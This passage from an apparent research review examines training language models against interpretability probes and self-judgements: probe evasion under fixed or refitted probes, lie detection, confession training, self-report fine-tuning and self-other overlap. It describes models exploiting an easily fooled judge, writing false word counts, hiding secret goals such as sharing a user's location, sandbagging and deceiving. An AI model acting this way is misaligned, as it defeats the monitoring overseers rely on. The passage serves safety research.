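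Prasad and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting the probes to labelled outputs from the model itself. But Gemini supplied those labels and also judged the final results in much the same way, so mistakes it made both times would not appear in the 58%. The researchers audited many labels by hand. They conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but say that further training might change this.

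### Whether to refit the probe during training

Using a frozen copy requires running a second model, so developers may prefer to read the scores from the model in training. The readout can then shift even if the probe's weights stay fixed, because the activations still change. Developers can instead refit the probe during training.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared a fixed probe, a continuously updated one and one refitted from scratch after every update. The fixed probe failed because the scores of harmful and harmless answers both fell until the average harmful answer was on the harmless side of the cutoff. In a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, the activations crossed the cutoff within the first five training steps. The updated and refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees, which left some with a direction almost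 unrelated to the original one. The most important factor was whether the probe was refitted to the changed activations at all.

Nanda is more worried about refitting than about a fixed probe. To evade a fixed probe, a model only has to avoid one direction. If developers refit the probe every 100 steps, say, it can find each new direction the model uses. The model could then evade it for long only by representing the concept in a form that no simple probe can read, which would also disable many of the tools researchers use to inspect models. He concedes that refitting probably makes the training more effective. The turning probes show that a concept can remain readable while it moves, but not for how long, so they don't settle the dispute.

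For the self-evaluation objection, the text used to refit a probe matters more than the refitting schedule. A probe refit on other people's text will track changes in how the model represents that text, but may miss a change that affects only the model's own answers. Refitting on the model's own answers avoids this problem but requires a steady supply of newly labeled answers.

In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment, newly fitted probes unexpectedly reached an AUROC of 0.926 on a model trained on preferences from a probe, but only 0.770 on one trained on preferences from a classifier given only the text. So a concept can become harder to read even without a readout in the reward. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer answers with low probe scores favors keeping the features that the probe uses. The difference may not be reliable, because it comes from one noisy run of each method.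 Using ten probes instead of one raised the AUROC of new probes to 0.992.

They also tried differentiating through the probe, the method that *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* expects to fail. The model learned to predict toxic internet comments while its loss included a penalty equal to the probe's estimate of toxicity:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · (probe's probability of toxicity)

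With λ = 1, the penalty did little good and little damage. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it. The probe's AUROC was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it, and new probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the scores mostly fell together and kept their order, much as they did for the fixed probe in the comparison of refitting schedules. But people wrote all the comments in this experiment, and the prediction loss covered the same text as the penalty. If the capability-entanglement argument is right, protection should be strongest in this case, so the result is weak evidence about a model's own answers.

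Many researchers want to keep interpretability tools out of training so that they can use them to check the finished model. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. That should help when a single readout no longer tracks the concept. It helps less when the distortion affects only the model's evaluation of itself, because every tool that reads the model's verdict would then give a wrong result, although independent labels would still expose the error.

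### Judging in a fresh context

Developers could instead try to hide who wrote the model's answer by copying it into a new conversation, presenting it as text of unknown origin, and taking the readout or verdict there. This targets the premise that the model can tell its own outputs from other text. In tests by Khullar and colleagues, a fresh context was enough for models to judge their own patches accurately. Developers may still be tempted to ask a follow-up question in the original conversation, because doing so reuses computation the model has already done.

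*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about dishonesty. The researchers asked open models a question neutrally and then again under pressure, for instance after telling the model to protect a family's public image. If the model contradicted its earlier answer, they treated the new answer as a possible lie. Models of all sizes detected such lies better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" The framing may not explain the whole difference, because the plain third-person prompt also let the model explain its reasoning, while the plain question about itself allowed only a single-letter answer.

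When a reward comes from a fresh context, training acts on how the model judges text in a user's message. This is much better, because the model also handles other people's text there, so a distortion is more likely to spread to judgements that prediction loss or ordinary tests cover. The distortion could still stay confined to the model's own answers if the model learned to recognise them by style. Rewriting each answer in neutral prose would make them harder to recognise, but it might also remove flaws the readout was supposed to catch, such as a misleading tone or a missing warning.

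Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on the earlier conversation. A dose that is safe for most adults may be dangerous for a user who has mentioned a liver condition. The new conversation must therefore include the earlier messages, and the model may be able to tell from them that an assistant like itself wrote the answer. Starting a new conversation also doesn't affect the judgement a model makes while writing, when it decides whether to add a warning.

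### Training on labelled examples of the model's own outputs

If prediction training rarely covers self-evaluation, developers can add examples of it. They would collect the model's answers, have independent judges label them, and train the model to evaluate each answer correctly within the conversation where it gave that answer. This raises p in the toy model. With the earlier numbers and no leakage, the distortion would fall to 0.1 if such examples made up 1% of the training text.

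That calculation assumes that the examples cover the outputs on which the concept might fail. Hopkins and colleagues found that this kind of training carries over poorly to new types of lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including false answers under pressure, agreement with mistaken users, and deliberately poor performance. They then trained Gemma-3 models on half the types of lie to say whether they had lied, and tested them on the other half.

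On types of lie included in the training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model, and more training didn't close the gap. Training on false denials of one ability helped with deliberately bad chess, where the model also understates its ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with lies told while playing a role. The models seem to have learned what each setting looks like more than what makes a statement a lie.

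Developers would therefore need enough labelled examples of each kind of output. A thousand labelled answers about medicines may not improve the model's judgement of its own financial advice. The labels can also be wrong. When GPT-5 reviewed the lies Hopkins and colleagues collected, about a quarter of the labels changed, and the researchers say they struggle to trust even their best ones. Some apparent lies may have been confusion, or a change in what the model believed while playing a role. Labels for harm would raise similar problems, and developers would have to renew them as the model's outputs changed.

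### Rewarding accurate self-reports

Another design trains self-judgement directly by rewarding it separately from the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a report after its answer when asked. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a violation doesn't reduce that reward.

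In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote false word counts after its sentences, then admitted in its report that the letter didn't meet the requirement. Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in 4.4% of cases on average.

OpenAI also trained the model with an easily fooled judge that scored both answers and confessions. The model's answers increasingly exploited the judge, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed nearly every time it had failed to comply. According to OpenAI, a truthful account is generally easier to write than a coherent false one. This gives the objection's last premise some support, because it shows that developers can encourage accurate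 self-judgement even while the main reward favours inaccurate answers.

Confessions don't stop the misbehaviour they report, though. Almost all the violations they missed came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, and a self-only distortion would produce unnoticed mistakes. If the model no longer applies its concept of harm to its own advice, it can sincerely report that the advice was safe. OpenAI trains confessions without independent labels of whether the model complied, so the reward would reflect the error only if the separate judge noticed it.

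Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) make this limit clearer with the self-report training in *Spilling the Beans*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully said whether the answer was correct. They tested it on long tasks in which hidden instructions gave it a secret goal, such as sharing a user's location, and told it not to reveal that goal. The original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, with very few false confessions, but pursued the goal as successfully as before.

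The training worked mainly when the errors were the model's own. In another version, the model learned to admit false answers that researchers had inserted in its turn, but it did not learn to produce them. It then revealed no details of its secret goals. Adding a system prompt that told the model to answer falsely made the errors more like its own and partly restored the effect. So practice in judging inserted mistakes is a poor substitute for practice in judging one's own. The paired test needs fresh outputs for the same reason.

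Li and colleagues then used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong in the same way. When they trained it to say that its wrong answer was false, which was true but contradicted its belief, most of its honesty on other tasks disappeared. When they trained it to affirm the wrong answer, which matched its belief, much of that honesty returned. Self-report training therefore seems to make a model more willing to say what it believes about its output. It doesn't correct false beliefs, so it protects better against a model knowingly judging its work too leniently than against a distorted concept.

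The model gave the fewest honest answers when asked whether its conduct was harmful, partly because some of its secret goals weren't clearly harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that chat training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful. When they trained the model to give false answers without training it to admit them, its accuracy in judging those answers fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Training that changes a model's answers can evidently make its reports about those answers less accurate. It isn't clear whether the model had come to believe its false answers or had become less truthful.

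### Bringing self and other together

If a self-only distortion needs separate representations of self and other, training could push them together. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, did this for a simple kind of deception. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they referred to the model or to a character called Bob, for instance about recommending a room to yourself or to Bob. They then trained the model to reduce

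D = average of (activation for self − activation for other)²

at one layer. In the main test, the model wants to steal a valuable object, and Bob, a burglar who wants it too, asks which room it is in. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The rate fell from 73.6% to about 17% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 100% to about 9% and 3% in models with 27 and 78 billion. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect.

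The models could still tell themselves from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, the two smaller models always correctly said where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95% of the time. The effect on deception didn't always carry over, since the smallest model still deceived Bob almost every time in a treasure hunt. Scores on a general chat benchmark fell slightly in the two larger models.

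For this objection, each pair would contain the same advice, presented once as the model's own and once as a stranger's. This would raise leakage in the toy model and so keep the distortion small, as long as prediction loss continued during reward training. Without prediction loss, the method could do harm, because D falls just as much when the model becomes lenient towards strangers as when it becomes accurate about itself. Holding the activations for the stranger's version fixed and changing only those for the model's own version should avoid this.

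*Artificial Empathy* (2026) objects that the method rests mainly on intuition and depends on finding the right representations of self and other. That is a serious problem here because Bob is a character in a story, and a model that treats him more like itself may still recognize its own writing by position or style. The two representations also shouldn't match completely, since a coding agent has to remember which changes it made.

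### Keeping beliefs out of the reward's reach

In *(highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes describes a design that would permanently separate the concept from the reward. He models it on the human brain. In his account, beliefs and desires occupy different parts of the brain, and beliefs learn from prediction errors while desires learn from reward. He simplifies desires to a linear function that scores how good the current plan or beliefs are.

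An interpretability tool can then read the beliefs and contribute to the reward, but the reward changes only the desires. As Byrnes puts it, "The loop doesn't close", so no gradient directly undermines what the tool measures. An assistant built this way might come to want to give the dangerous advice, but the reward couldn't directly make it believe the advice was safe.

The objection's premise about reward training would no longer hold, at least for direct pressure on the concept. The system could still have wrong beliefs about its own outputs, because prediction had rarely tested them. That would become less likely if the system kept learning from what happened after it acted. For example, if a user returned to say that the dose had made them ill, this would produce a prediction error about the system's own advice. A frozen copy also prevents the reward from changing a concept, but it can't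 learn from events like this.

Byrnes qualified his claim in a footnote added in February 2026. Suppose a system already has one deceptive plan that triggers the alarm and another that doesn't. Reward won't create the undetected plan directly, but it will make the plan more common if the system happens to try it. The system might also reach such a plan by small steps, each earning slightly more reward than the last. Separating beliefs from desires therefore doesn't remove the familiar problem of selecting outputs that the readout misjudges.

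Byrnes says that the approach may not be viable, and that human social instincts built on it are less reliably kind in practice than in theory. Developers also can't simply apply it to current language models, which don't store beliefs and desires in separate places. A commenter suggested using interpretability-based rewards to update only the parameters responsible for desires, but added that it isn't clear whether such parameters exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable.
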